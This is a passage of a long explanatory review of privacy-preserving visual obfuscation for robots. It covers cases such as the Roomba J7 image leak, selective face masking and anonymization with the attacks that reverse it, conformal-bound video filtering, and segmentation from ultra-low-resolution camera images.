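# Visual obfuscation for privacy in robot perception: what it protects, what it costs the robot, and whether it can be undone

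## Why a robot's camera is a privacy problem, and how images are obscured

Visual obfuscation is any change to visual data meant to hide private content while leaving the data useful for a task. A familiar example is blurring a bystander's face on television, where the picture only has to be good enough for human viewers. A robot's images must also be usable for navigation. A vacuum cleaner, a delivery robot or a hospital assistant must tell a doorway from a wall and a cable from a rug, and many of them use cameras to do it, but hardly any need to read a letter lying on a table. Researchers in robotics and computer vision have therefore tried to blur, mask, coarsen or otherwise transform what the camera records or sends, so that the robot can keep working while the letter stays private. They disagree about how to do this and how much protection it gives.

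### Two cases

The best-documented failure dates from 2020, when development versions of the Roomba J7, a robot vacuum from the American company iRobot, took pictures inside the homes of test users. The pictures went to iRobot's servers and then to Scale AI, a company that hires contractors to label data for training AI, as the reporter Eileen Guo explained in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online*. Guo's magazine, MIT Technology Review, published its investigation in December 2022 and followed it a month later with *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). Gig workers in Venezuela who were hired to label objects in the pictures could see people's faces in some of them. The workers shared at least 15 images, including one of a minor and one of a woman on the toilet, in online groups where they discussed their work.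 These groups were on Facebook and the chat app Discord, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022).

iRobot had arranged every transfer of the images except the last, so nobody had to break into anything to get them. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, replied that the company needed such images to train object recognition, and that the people concerned had signed consent agreements. The agreements that testers showed to MIT Technology Review mentioned machine learning but not that other people would look at the pictures. The privacy advocate Albert Fox Cahn also objected that a tester's signature has to serve as consent for everyone else in the home. Angle's argument about training does not rule out obscuring parts of the images, because a labeller who outlines a sofa needs to see the sofa but not the face of the person sitting on it.

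In 2026 the San Francisco start-up Tau Robotics was renting out humanoid robots to clean homes. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, told ABC News in *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that a person operates each robot from a central location with some help from AI. Tau's technicians wear virtual-reality goggles that show them the robot's view of the home, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026) reports that, under the company's privacy policy, cameras on the robot's head and wrists record the whole session, and depth data record the layout of rooms and objects. The policy also says that Tau trains its models on the footage and keeps it indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion.

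The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) found in the same policy that Tau does not blur faces and trains on the video as recorded. The policy does, however, exclude bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in, keep microphones off, restrict the live feed to an operator station inside Tau's own facility, and let an outside labelling vendor view footage but not download it. View-only access offers little protection, because the Roomba pictures reached the press as screenshots. Few households have taken the risk so far. By November 2026 Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings, still with remote pilots, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). 1X, which makes the household humanoid Neo, also trains on what its robots record during real tasks, though owners can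 opt out, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*.

### From the lens to the training set

Whether an obscured image is safe depends on who has it. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they can see and what they know about the obfuscation. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots built on large AI models, grades the attacker's access as none, black-box, gray-box or white-box. In the usual sense of these terms, a black-box attacker can submit images and see the outputs, a gray-box attacker knows part of the mechanism, and a white-box attacker can inspect all of it. Blurring a photograph may defeat a labeller who only looks at it but fail against an engineer who knows the exact width of the blur. It therefore helps to follow one image along its route and ask who has access to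 it at each stage.

The advantage of obscuring an image at the lens is that there is not yet a file for anyone to steal. A chip inside the camera can encrypt or de-identify a picture before transmission, but *To image, or not to image* (2022), a paper about cameras whose optics erase unwanted objects, points out that the original already exists in digital form by then, and an attack can come right after digitisation.

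Images can next be exposed at the sensor and the onboard computer, where any system that obscures them in software holds the sharp original, if only for a moment. Babiloni (2026), in *Tu robot aspirador sabe algo más que aspirar*, recounts how researchers in 2024 exploited a flaw in the Deebot X2, a vacuum from the Chinese company Ecovacs, and watched through its camera. An intruder with this much access could copy the obfuscation software and learn exactly how it works, but would have little reason to when the originals are available. The attacker may also live in the house. Babiloni describes a Taiwanese man who used a robot vacuum in 2023 to record his wife's affair and was sentenced to five months in prison for invading her privacy. These risks are greater than with a fixed camera because a robot can move. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that an attacker can steer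 a robot towards people in private settings, so a family cannot rely on knowing which areas are out of the camera's view.

Many robots then send data to a cloud service because they lack the computing power to process it on board. *Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation* (2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that asks a remote server to work out where it is. The provider's staff, and anyone who compromises the provider, can see whatever arrives and probably know how the robot produced it. *Privacy Adversarial Network* (2020), which deals with mobile phones, assumes that attackers have the encoder (the network that turns a picture into a list of numbers before sending), because every user's device carries a copy. In *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, Xu and Ayday (2026) make a similar assumption for home robots, because a service has to understand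 the data's format to use it. They call this assumption conservative, but it is also sensible, since a filter installed in thousands of vacuum cleaners will not stay secret for long.

A remote operator is a different sort of observer. Operators watch continuous video, pick up context from one room to the next, and can drive the robot closer for a better look. They don't need to understand the mathematics of a blur. *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, by Butler, Huang and colleagues, described the operator's presence in the home as a serious privacy risk in 2015, when such robots were still rare outside jobs like bomb disposal.

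Copies also end up in logs. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* explains that its four-legged robot Spot collects performance data, which customers may send to the company so that it can find and fix faults. If a log contains camera frames or maps, support engineers can see them today, and so can anyone who gains access to the archive in ten years. Those later viewers can try restoration methods that did not exist when the robot made the recording.

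The final stage is the training set, where the problem with the Roomba images arose. Training images can show people other than customers. The law firm CMS notes in *Data protection and Physical AI* that robots that learn from human demonstrations record the demonstrator, often an employee, and whatever home or workshop is in the background. Some makers obscure images before this stage. Schneier (2024), in *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*, reproduces a statement from Ecovacs that it anonymises opted-in users' data on the machine itself, before upload. According to CHOICE's *What your robot vacuum knows about you*, the company's privacy policy describes blurring areas where the device detects the shape of a human body. Blurring images on the way to the training server would help against a labeller but not against an intruder on the live camera, and Ecovacs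 has had to worry about both. The people who build a training set may also hold both original and obscured versions of the images, which are ideal for teaching a network to undo the obfuscation. Deletion also has a limit at this stage, as Tau concedes that it cannot un-train a model that a customer's footage has already shaped.

### What robots use images for

Visual localization means working out a camera's position and orientation by comparing its image with a stored map or image set. Object detection puts a box around each thing the software recognises and names it. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel with the kind of thing it shows, such as floor, chair or person. Navigation plans a path to a goal using the robot's position and the obstacles around it; in object-goal navigation, the goal is an object to find, such as a sofa. In learned control, a network maps the camera image more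 or less directly to movements. Gong and colleagues describe a recent family of these networks, vision-language-action models, which also take a spoken or written instruction.

These tasks need different information from the image. Localization depends on small, distinctive details that look the same when the robot returns. Navigation can work from the shape of the free floor alone. It is hard to say in advance which details matter for learned control, because no engineer chose them.

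The standard score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The score for one class, such as chair, is the number of pixels that both the software and the correct answer mark as chair, divided by the number that at least one of them marks as chair. If each marks 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 80/120, or about 0.67. The mIoU is the average over all classes and runs from 0 to 1.

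### The basic operations

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In a grey picture each pixel usually has a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour picture has three such grids.

Blackout sets every pixel in a chosen region to 0. Replacement by synthetic content fills the region with something invented, such as a generated face. One formula covers both:

output = M × S + (1 − M) × original

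Here M is a mask, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and S is the filler. For blackout, S is zero everywhere. Both operations depend on M, so they leave a face outside the mask unchanged. If the filler is a synthetic face instead of a black rectangle, later software may still detect a person there.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and the pixels around it. The weight of a pixel x columns and y rows away is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²), so near pixels count most, and a larger σ gives a stronger blur. With the rough weights ¼, ½, ¼, a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 becomes 0, 25, 50, 25, 0, which spreads out the bright dot without changing its total brightness.

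Pixelation divides the image into blocks and gives every pixel in a block the block's average value. Four pixels of 10, 30, 20 and 40 become 25, 25, 25 and 25. Lowering the resolution keeps that 25 only once, so the image itself shrinks. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB* (2026) uses colour images of 16×12 pixels. Each has 192 pixels, one for every 1,600 in a 640×480 image. Software can shrink a sharp image afterwards, but only a camera that records at low resolution from the start leaves no sharp original on the robot.

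Averaging is a many-to-one transformation, meaning that different originals can produce the same output, so no one can identify the original from the output alone. For example, 41 ordered pairs of whole numbers average to 20, including (10, 30) and (20, 20), and someone who sees only the 20 needs outside knowledge to choose among them. Such knowledge is often available because real rooms and faces do not look like random numbers. An ideal Gaussian blur, computed without rounding, is not many-to-one, but whether anyone can reverse a blur in practice is disputed.

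Researchers who try to restore images usually report two scores. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between restored and original pixels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Suppose the original pair was (10, 30) and the attacker guesses (20, 20). Each pixel is off by 10, the MSE is 100, and the PSNR is about 28 decibels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows:

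SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

The μ terms are the average brightness of each window, the squared σ terms are the variances, σₓᵧ is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Treated as a single window, the guess of (20, 20) scores about 0.37 with the usual constants, because it matches the average but loses all the contrast.

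On both scales, a higher score means the restored image is closer to the original, but neither scale measures privacy. A restored bank statement can match the original almost everywhere but have the wrong account number, and a neighbour could recognise a restored face even if it scores badly.

### What people may want hidden

"Private content" includes at least five things. The most obvious is identity, which is easiest to tell from a face but can be revealed in other ways. The second is readable text. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, told CBS News that Tau's cameras might capture receipts and bills. The third is possessions, from medicine bottles to jewellery, and the fourth is activity, meaning what people do and when. The fifth is the layout of the home, which a robot can reveal without sending a photograph. Babiloni points out that a vacuum's map already includes the size of the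 home, the furniture and even the types of floor.

An operation that hides one of these can leave the others visible. Blurring the woman's face in the Roomba picture prevents a stranger from identifying her from it, but anyone can still see what she is doing, and someone who knows the bathroom may know who she is. A depth image contains no legible print but records the shape of the room very well. A claim that a method "preserves privacy" therefore means little unless we know what the method hides and from whom.

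### Four views and four questions

The proposals for robots fall into four camps, which differ mainly over where on the image's route to act.

One approach is to hide only the sensitive parts of an image. In *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception*, Choi, Yang and Chinchali (2025) let the user state a rule, such as never showing a face when a person is present. Their software then detects and blurs objects in each frame until the frame satisfies the rule, leaving the rest of the picture sharp for the robot.

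Another approach would record at very low resolution, so that no face or page is ever legible and nothing has to be found and blurred. In *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to segment such images and used it on a real robot searching for objects.

A third group wants the optics to scramble or erase private content before the sensor records it so that, as *To image, or not to image* explains, there is no original image for a thief to copy.

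The remaining approach is to capture sharp images, keep them on the robot and send out only what a task needs. For navigation, Xu and Ayday propose sending a description of the free space that doesn't identify the furniture.

Four questions divide these camps. The first is whether an attacker can restore an obscured image. An attempt to do so is called a reconstruction attack, and it threatens any method that relies on blurring or coarsening. The second is whether someone can rebuild a scene from the maps that robots use to find their position, even when the maps contain no pictures. In an inversion attack, the attacker trains a network to turn map points or image features back into a picture. The third is what an observer can learn without restoring anything. Residual inference means learning a private fact from what the obfuscation leaves behind, and re-identification means matching an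 obscured person or place to a known one. The fourth is how much worse the robot does its job once the detail is gone.

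## The case for hiding only the sensitive parts of an image

Most of what a household robot sees is carpet, table legs and skirting boards, which would not interest someone spying on the home. Supporters of selective hiding conclude that software should find and hide only the few regions that could identify or embarrass someone, and leave the rest of the image sharp. *ComPrivDet* (2026) similarly argues that protecting a whole video from a smart building's cameras wastes computing power, because faces and number plates appear in only some frames. For a robot, hiding too much is a more serious problem, because the robot may bump into a table leg that it sees only as a blur.

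Selective hiding also fits what people ask for. When Butler and colleagues asked 47 people in 2015 whether they would show a remote operator clearer images in return for better work, 59% agreed with conditions, such as keeping certain objects or rooms obscured, and only 19% agreed unconditionally. *A Real-Time Diminished Reality Approach to Privacy in MR Collaboration* (2025) cites user studies in which participants preferred a separate switch for each object over blanking whole regions. 1X promises that Neo will blur the faces of people who don't wish to appear on video, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*, while The Jerusalem Post describes blurring whole figures so that the operator cannot see them.

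### Filtered video for remote operators

In robotics the approach goes back to the same 2015 study, in which Butler and colleagues filtered the whole image but suggested targeted detection as a later supplement. They wanted human operators because software could not yet recognise many household objects, so they could not rely on it to find the sensitive ones.

They began by asking 50 people what would concern them about a remotely operated robot at home. Privacy came up in 22 of the answers, before the survey had mentioned it. Respondents worried more about bank statements than about jewellery, and most of the information they rated as highly sensitive was printed on something, so the researchers looked for filters that destroy text. They tried four:

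- a Gaussian blur with a σ of 5 pixels, roughly the least that made most of the text in their images illegible
- an edge filter, which keeps only outlines
- a superpixel filter, which groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and gives each group its average colour, so that objects keep crisp borders but lose their print
- a superpixel filter that also rotates every hue by 180 degrees, to disguise familiar brands

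The 47 people in the second survey rated pictures of nine objects, from a credit card to a pair of trousers, and were most comfortable with the two superpixel filters.

Eighteen participants then operated a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, from behind a barrier. They had four minutes to put three objects into a box. Each participant used a clean view, an obscured view (colour-shifted superpixels, plus a colourless 3D image of only the objects on the table) and a view that replaced every object with a plain box. Participants placed about as many objects with the obscured view as with the clean one. They rated it 0.67 points harder to use than the clean view but 2.06 points better for privacy. The researchers also asked them to snoop, and some pushed objects around to read the labels or carried them up to the camera. Snooping doubled their scores on a quiz about what was on the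 table when they had the clean view, but brought no significant gain with the other two.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one simple task and 18 people, too few to rule out a modest loss of performance. It also doesn't show whether software could do better by choosing what to hide.

### Detect, mask, fill, release

Detectors have improved enough since 2015 for researchers to build systems that do choose. These systems work in four steps.

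The detector gives each box it draws a score between 0 and 1, and the designer sets the minimum score for keeping a box. A lower threshold catches more people but also more objects that aren't people. In *OpenVeil*, Yang and Hostens (2026) wanted to publish video of calves without showing the farm workers who walk through it. They keep every box that scores at least 0.05, then use a second network to reject those that probably don't show a person. They chose such a low threshold because they consider a missed person worse than an unnecessary mosaic.

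Next, the software turns each box into a mask. The *Privacy-Aware Camera 2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that traces each person's outline, erases the pixels inside it and supplies a stick figure to show what the person is doing. An outline hides less of the scene than a rectangle, but it reveals the person's silhouette. *MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026), a privacy system for smart glasses, avoids this by using plain grey rectangles. Yang and Hostens enlarge each box by 20% of its width and height on every side, in case the detector's box misses an arm.

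The third step fills the masked region, and the fourth releases the result. Umair and colleagues mask each frame before any app can store or send it. They also encrypt the removed regions, so a trusted third party can later release the keys if the bystander consents.

As with any software method, the device holds the sharp original image in memory before the detector runs. Umair and colleagues acknowledge that they do not defend against someone who has compromised the glasses.

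### What to put in the gap

Blackout is the safest fill because it replaces every face with solid black, leaving nothing inside the mask to restore. The robot also loses everything there, including which way a person is facing. Blur keeps rough colours and shapes, so a robot can often still tell that a person is present, but an attacker may be able to reverse the blur.

Inpainting fills the gap with a plausible guess based on the surroundings. If the software removes a whole person and paints in floor, the picture looks natural, but a robot that steers by it could drive into the person. This kind of inpainting is therefore better suited to images for people to view than to live navigation.

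A synthetic face leaves the person in place and changes only who they appear to be. It can preserve useful cues such as gaze, which some work on traffic safety depends on (Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues, 2026, *HYDRO*). Software can erase the original face and generate a new one from the surroundings. *HYDRO* explains that the generator then never receives the person's identity, so it has little to leak. Software can instead transform the original face, which preserves expression and gaze better but may carry traces of the identity into the result.

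Kung, Varanka and colleagues (2025), in *NullFace*, take the second route. They use a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise from them step by step. The method first works backwards from the photograph to find the noise from which the model would recreate it. A face-recognition network then summarises the person's identity as a list of numbers, and the software flips the sign of every number. Finally the diffusion model generates the picture again, and after the first 70 steps the flipped identity begins to steer it:

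noise estimate = λ × (estimate steered by the flipped identity) + (1 − λ) × (unsteered estimate)

With λ set to 10, as in their main tests, the formula magnifies the effect of the flipped identity tenfold. This pushes the new face away from the real one, while the starting noise and the unsteered estimate preserve the pose and expression.

Kung and colleagues measure protection by the re-identification rate, the share of altered faces that a recognition network correctly matches to their originals. When NullFace changed the whole face, the rate was 0.08% on CelebA-HQ, a standard set of celebrity portraits. A user can leave parts of the face unaltered, for instance to show a doctor a skin condition, but the rate rose to around 30% when the eyes and nose were visible. A version that erased the face first had even lower rates than NullFace, but its errors in head pose were more than twice as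 large.

Kung and colleagues also tried to reverse the process by applying a flipped identity to the altered faces, hoping that the two flips would cancel out. This raised the rate only to 0.31%. They argue that an attacker would also need settings such as λ, which they assume are secret. But the code is public, so an attacker could run it on thousands of photographs and train a network on the before-and-after pairs, an attack they did not try.

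Rosberg and colleagues did test whether other methods could be undone. For each one, they trained a network to turn altered faces back into originals, using only pairs of original and altered pictures and no knowledge of how the method worked. Against five methods that transform the original face, the attack recovered the identity in 72% to 100% of cases, depending on the method and on how strict a match they required. One of the five, FIVA, had been among the best at defeating ordinary face recognition. Against RiDDLE, which alters the face in the internal code of an image generator, the attack succeeded in 17% to 47% of cases. Their own method, HYDRO, adds a little random noise to the altered face and then cleans up the picture. This step cut the attack's success to between 2% and 8%. Without it, HYDRO did about as badly as the rest.

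Rosberg and colleagues did not attack NullFace, so these figures don't transfer to it. *FaceAnonyMixer* (2025) reports that its faces withstood an attacker trained on pairs, so the weakness is not universal. But a rate of 0.08% against ordinary face recognition is very little evidence of what a trained attacker could recover.

Some synthetic faces are reversible by design, so that police, for example, can recover an identity later. Labarbarie, Itier and Puech (2025), in *Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models*, use a secret key to scramble the noise from which their model generates the new face. With the right key, two of their three recognition networks matched about 70% of the restored faces to the right person, while a key with a single wrong bit failed completely. They also point out that G2Face, one of the five methods that Rosberg and colleagues broke, hides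 the original inside the altered image and needs no key to recover it. A robot maker that buys face replacement from a supplier should therefore check whether it was designed to be reversible.

### Letting the owner write the rule

Choi and colleagues address a different problem, which is how an owner can say what to hide and know whether the robot has done it. Their system is called PCVS, for privacy-constrained video streaming. The owner's rule must hold in every frame. For a robot carrying objects and cleaning in a private home, the rule was:

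always (no laptop AND no medication AND no person)

For each new frame, a detector scores how likely it is that each listed item is present. Such scores tend to be overconfident, so PCVS corrects them with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the detector's errors on a set of labelled images to turn a raw score into a minimum probability of being right. From these probabilities PCVS calculates a lower bound on the chance that the frame obeys the rule, and multiplies it by the bound for the video so far:

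bound after this frame = bound before it × bound for this frame

In the paper's example, earlier frames have a bound of 0.8 and the new one has 0.7, so their product is 0.56. If the product is below a threshold the owner has chosen, PCVS blurs or blacks out more of the listed items and checks again. Otherwise it releases the frame.

The system reached a bound of 0.81 for the indoor robot's whole run, so the owner can be at least 81% confident that no listed item was left visible at any point. A wheeled ground robot on five driving tasks, with rules about road signs, number plates and faces, reached 0.84, and a drone monitoring a city stayed above 0.80. Choi and colleagues report that the ground robot drove identically with and without the concealment.

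This is more than most privacy filters offer, but the guarantee assumes that the labelled images resemble what the robot will see. A detector calibrated on tidy, well-lit rooms may do worse in a dark bedroom than its bound implies. The labels also record only whether an item is present, so the owner cannot learn from the bound whether the blur covers all of a face or whether someone could reverse it.

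The bound also weakens over time because it is the product of the per-frame bounds, none of which can exceed 1. Once it drops below the threshold, more blurring in later frames cannot raise it again. To stay above 0.80 for an hour at 14 frames per second, the average frame would need a bound higher than 0.99999, so the guarantee suits short clips much better than a robot that works all day.

Finally, the guarantee applies to the rule as written, which may not be what the owner meant. Choi and colleagues wanted the ground robot to hide human faces, and gave it this rule:

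always ((if bicycle, then no person) OR (if person, then no face))

If there is no bicycle in the frame, the first half of the rule is automatically true, which makes the whole rule true. The robot could then show every pedestrian's face and still comply. Experts in formal logic can make this mistake, so homeowners will need ready-made rules to choose from.

Speed is another limit, because processing time grows in proportion to the number of items on the list. Each item takes 69 milliseconds per frame on a graphics processor and 159 on an ordinary processor, so the three items in the indoor rule would allow about five frames per second on the graphics processor and two on the ordinary one.

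### The faces a detector misses

Everything so far depends on the detector. Suppose it finds 99% of faces in each frame and its misses are independent of one another. A person who stays in view for a 300-frame clip, about ten seconds of video, will be exposed in three frames on average (300 × 0.01). The chance that their face is hidden in every frame is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Anyone with the recording can pause it, and one sharp frame may be enough to identify the person.

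Scattered misses like these are easy to repair. If the detector finds a face in frames 100 and 102 but not in 101, it is safe to assume the face was there in 101 too, and the software can cover it.

Real misses come in runs because consecutive frames are almost identical. If the detector misses a woman because she is bending over with her back to the camera, it will probably keep missing her until she turns round. A detector with the same 1% miss rate might cover the face in 99 clips and expose it throughout the hundredth. The average is still three exposed frames per clip, but the person in the hundredth clip gets no protection, and a viewer has ten seconds to look at them.

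Yang and Hostens saw such gaps in their barn footage, where up to 3.4 seconds, or 85 frames at 25 frames per second, could pass between two detections of the same person. Their cameras often showed only a pair of boots behind a pen wall, a body cut off by the edge of the picture, or a small figure at the far end of a pen. A robot vacuum, which films from just above the floor, will also see many partial bodies.

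In 731 test frames containing 172 people, a face detector found the faces of only 66. Face blurring would have left the other 106 people unaltered, and acquaintances may still recognise them by their clothes or build. The best rival whole-body detector covered 126 people when Yang and Hostens set it to the same false-alarm rate as OpenVeil. OpenVeil covered all 172, but the test favoured it, because the researchers compiled the list of people while checking OpenVeil's own suggestions and could have overlooked anyone it missed.

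To bridge gaps in detection, OpenVeil keeps each mosaic in place for two seconds before and after the frames in which it found the person. This works well for a recording, but a live stream would have to run two seconds late to cover the time before the first detection, which is awkward for an operator steering a robot. Extending the mosaic also doesn't protect a person the detector never finds.

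The published tests of PCVS provide little evidence about this problem. Choi and colleagues assembled their test videos from still photographs, for instance by inserting pictures of people at random among unrelated images. PCVS concealed 97% of the private items in those videos on average, but a difficult pose did not carry over from one picture to the next as it would in a real home. The multiplied bound can still hold when misses occur in runs, because runs leave more clips with no misses than independent misses would. But if the cause of a run, such as a person lying on the floor, is missing from the calibration images, the bound is too optimistic for every frame of the run.

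Yang and Hostens add a human check. For a dataset of 50.8 million frames, one of them spent about 2.4 hours reviewing the frames where errors were most likely. A robot company could do the same with footage before adding it to a training set, if customers accept that one trusted reviewer will see what the detector missed. A live feed leaves no time for review, so the operator sees any face the detector misses as soon as it appears.

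## The case for recording at very low resolution

Ultra-low-resolution sensing, which uses images of roughly 16×16 pixels, appeals mainly because the camera never records a legible face, so privacy does not depend on a detector finding every face. An intruder who takes over the robot also gets only the coarse images. Supporters add that many robot tasks need little detail, since a very blurry photograph is often enough to tell a sofa from a doorway.

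In *Extreme Low Resolution Activity Recognition with Multi-Siamese Embedding Learning*, Ryoo, Kim and Yang (2017) argued that home cameras, including those on robots, should record at very low resolution. A hacker who breaks into an ordinary camera could watch a household's private life around the clock. They argued that a face in a 16×12 image covers far less than 5×5 pixels, too few to identify anyone, but that a robot could still work out what is going on around it.

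### Early systems

The first researchers in this area wanted to recognise what people were doing. *Privacy-Preserving Human Activity Recognition from Extreme Low Resolution* (2016) suggested a camera that would normally operate at very low resolution and switch to a sharp image only if the coarse one pointed to an emergency. *Modeling the Trade-off of Privacy Preservation and Activity Recognition on Low-Resolution Images* (2023) also favours lowering the resolution of the sensor itself, and gives the example of an older woman trying to stand up from a couch.

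A slight camera movement can change the pixel values of a coarse image a lot even when the scene stays the same, a problem that sharp images mostly avoid. Suppose a white door frame on a black wall is exactly one pixel wide. If it lines up with the pixel grid, two neighbouring pixels might read 100 and 0. If the camera moves by half a pixel, both read 50. Ryoo and colleagues therefore made 75 coarse versions of each training video, shifting and rotating the picture slightly before shrinking it, and trained a network to give all 75 nearly the same internal description. The network identified the right action out of 51 in 37.7% of test clips, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method and about 2% for random guessing. On videos from cameras worn by dogs, its accuracy was 69.4% across ten activities.

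*Privacy-Preserving Robot Vision with Anonymized Faces by Extreme Low Resolution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to a mobile robot, but keeps only faces at low resolution. The camera detects faces in a very low-resolution image, keeps each one at 15×15 pixels and raises the resolution of the background. The robot could still run ORB-SLAM2, a widely used program that builds a map and tracks the camera's position in it. The camera's memory never holds a sharp image of a detected face. But if the detector misses a face, the camera will presumably sharpen it along with the background, so this design shares the main weakness of selective hiding.

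### Segmenting a room from 256 pixels

A group at the University of Bonn also does without a sharp background. The system in *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs* produces a 384×384 segmentation map from a single 16×16 colour image.

Reducing a 384×384 image to 16×16 averages each 24×24 block, or 576 pixels, into one. Suppose a dark chair leg six pixels wide runs down through a block of pale floor. It fills a quarter of the block, so the averaged pixel is a little darker than its neighbours. A shadow could produce the same pixel, so the system has to rely on the surrounding pixels and on what rooms usually look like to tell the two apart.

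A super-resolution network enlarges the image to 384×384 and fills in likely detail, then a segmentation network, DeepLabv3+, labels the result. The Bonn group trained the two networks together so that they could use errors in the labels to improve the enlargement as well.

Training a network to enlarge images well does not necessarily make them easier to segment. Super-resolution networks are normally trained to match the original photograph or to produce something that looks like a real one. At 16×16 the fine detail is gone. The network can keep its average error low by producing a smooth blur, but that loses the borders between objects. It can produce a more realistic image by inventing edges and textures, but these may be in the wrong place and cause segmentation errors. In the group's measurements, the coarse images had a better PSNR against the originals than the final system's enlargements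 (20.0 versus 15.1 decibels), but were far harder for DeepLab to segment.

The group eased the conflict by changing what counts as a good enlargement. Researchers often train super-resolution networks against a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real photographs. Here the discriminator receives each picture with its label map and learns to distinguish real photographs with correct labels from generated pictures with predicted labels. The super-resolution network therefore gains little from a realistic picture if the labels don't fit.

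The group also added a feature loss. A large pretrained vision network summarises the original and the enlargement as two lists of numbers, and the loss grows as the lists diverge. This encourages the enlargement to keep the features that distinguish a sofa from a table, even if it gets individual pixels wrong. The total that training tries to reduce is:

total loss = (1 − α) × (0.5 × pixel error + 0.01 × feature loss + 0.01 × discriminator loss) + α × labelling error

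The best results came with α at 0.3. Raising it to 0.5 gave the labels more weight but made them worse. The enlargements from this training separate the classes by colour more strongly than real photographs do.

The table gives the mIoU on 667 test images of indoor scenes, always with DeepLab as the segmentation network.

| Input and training | mIoU |
|---|---|
| 384×384 image | 0.42 |
| 16×16 image fed straight to DeepLab | 0.07 |
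| 16×16, enlarged first, neither network retrained for the joint task | 0.12 |
| 16×16, only the super-resolution network trained for the task | 0.16 |
| 16×16, only DeepLab trained for the task | 0.26 |
| 16×16, both trained together in the ordinary way | 0.26 |
| 16×16, both trained together with the Bonn method | 0.31 |

The method recovers about three quarters of the full-resolution score, which is impressive for an input of 256 pixels. The evidence that ordinary joint training does harm is weaker. With DeepLab, joint training scored almost exactly the same as training the segmentation network alone, but it lowered the mIoU by about 0.03 and 0.04 with the other two segmentation networks the group tried. Most of the improvement came from the discriminator, since the score was 0.28 without it and 0.30 without the feature loss.

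The system can find a sofa but can't reliably tell exactly where it ends, because colours bleed across the edges of objects in the enlargements. The errors are worst for thin objects. The system processes about 17 images a second on a laptop's graphics processor, which is fast enough for a slow indoor robot.

### Finding a sofa with a 16×16 view

The Bonn group then tried the system on a small wheeled robot, the OrionStar GreetingBot Mini, which had to find a sofa, a chair, a table or a painting using only its colour camera. The robot turned on the spot and took ten images, one every 36 degrees. If the target appeared in none of them, the robot followed the middle of the visible floor to a new position and looked again. Once it found the target, it turned until the target was centred and moved forward 20 centimetres at a time.

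The group ran 40 trials, with five attempts at each object from each of two starting points. The robot succeeded in 85.0% of trials with 16×16 images, compared with 92.5% at full resolution. With the two best rival methods for 16×16 images, it succeeded in 65.0% and 62.5%.

The gap between coarse and sharp vision is therefore only three trials out of 40, too few to show how much low resolution hurts the robot's performance. The group also counted a trial as successful when pixels labelled as the target filled more than 40% of the image, so the score depends partly on the segmentation it is supposed to test. All the targets were fairly large, but a robot vacuum also has to avoid cables and socks, which could fit within a single pixel.

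The robot's camera recorded ordinary images, and software shrank them to 16×16, as the group acknowledges. Ryoo and colleagues also shrank existing videos. Shrinking images in software is a fair way to test segmentation, but it doesn't test the central privacy claim, because the robot held a sharp original of every frame. A real 16×16 sensor would have its own noise and optics, and the network might need retraining to cope with them. Until someone builds the robot around such a sensor, it has the same weakness as a robot that blurs its images in software.

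### Is anything still readable?

The Bonn group tested privacy on 130 images, each showing a face, a debit card, a passport or a private chat. They shrank the images to several sizes and asked a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures, whether each image contained readable private information. The model answered no for every image at 16×16 pixels, but for only 66% at 32×32.

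The result was very different when the group asked the model only whether the image contained private information. It then answered yes for 52% of the 16×16 images. The group attributes this to the model recognising shapes, such as the outline of a card, and considers readability the better test. That makes sense for a card number, which is harmless if nobody can read it, but less sense for private content that isn't text, such as a person on the toilet, where a rough outline may be enough to violate privacy.

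The model also misses private content. It reported nothing readable in 27% of the full-resolution images, even though the group had chosen every image because it showed something private. When asked only whether a face was present, it flagged 63% of faces at 16×16 but, oddly, 79% at 8×8, where the images contain less information.

More importantly, this result is a model's judgement, not the outcome of a reconstruction attack. The group asked the same question about enlarged versions of the 16×16 images and again got no readable content, but they had designed the enlarging network to help with segmentation, not to recover faces. They did not try to match the faces to known people or to combine the many slightly different frames that a moving robot records.

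If we accept the model's judgement, 16×16 is a sensible compromise. On the same 130 images, mIoU fell from 0.27 to 0.16 at 8×8 but rose only to 0.30 at 32×32.

### What people want hidden

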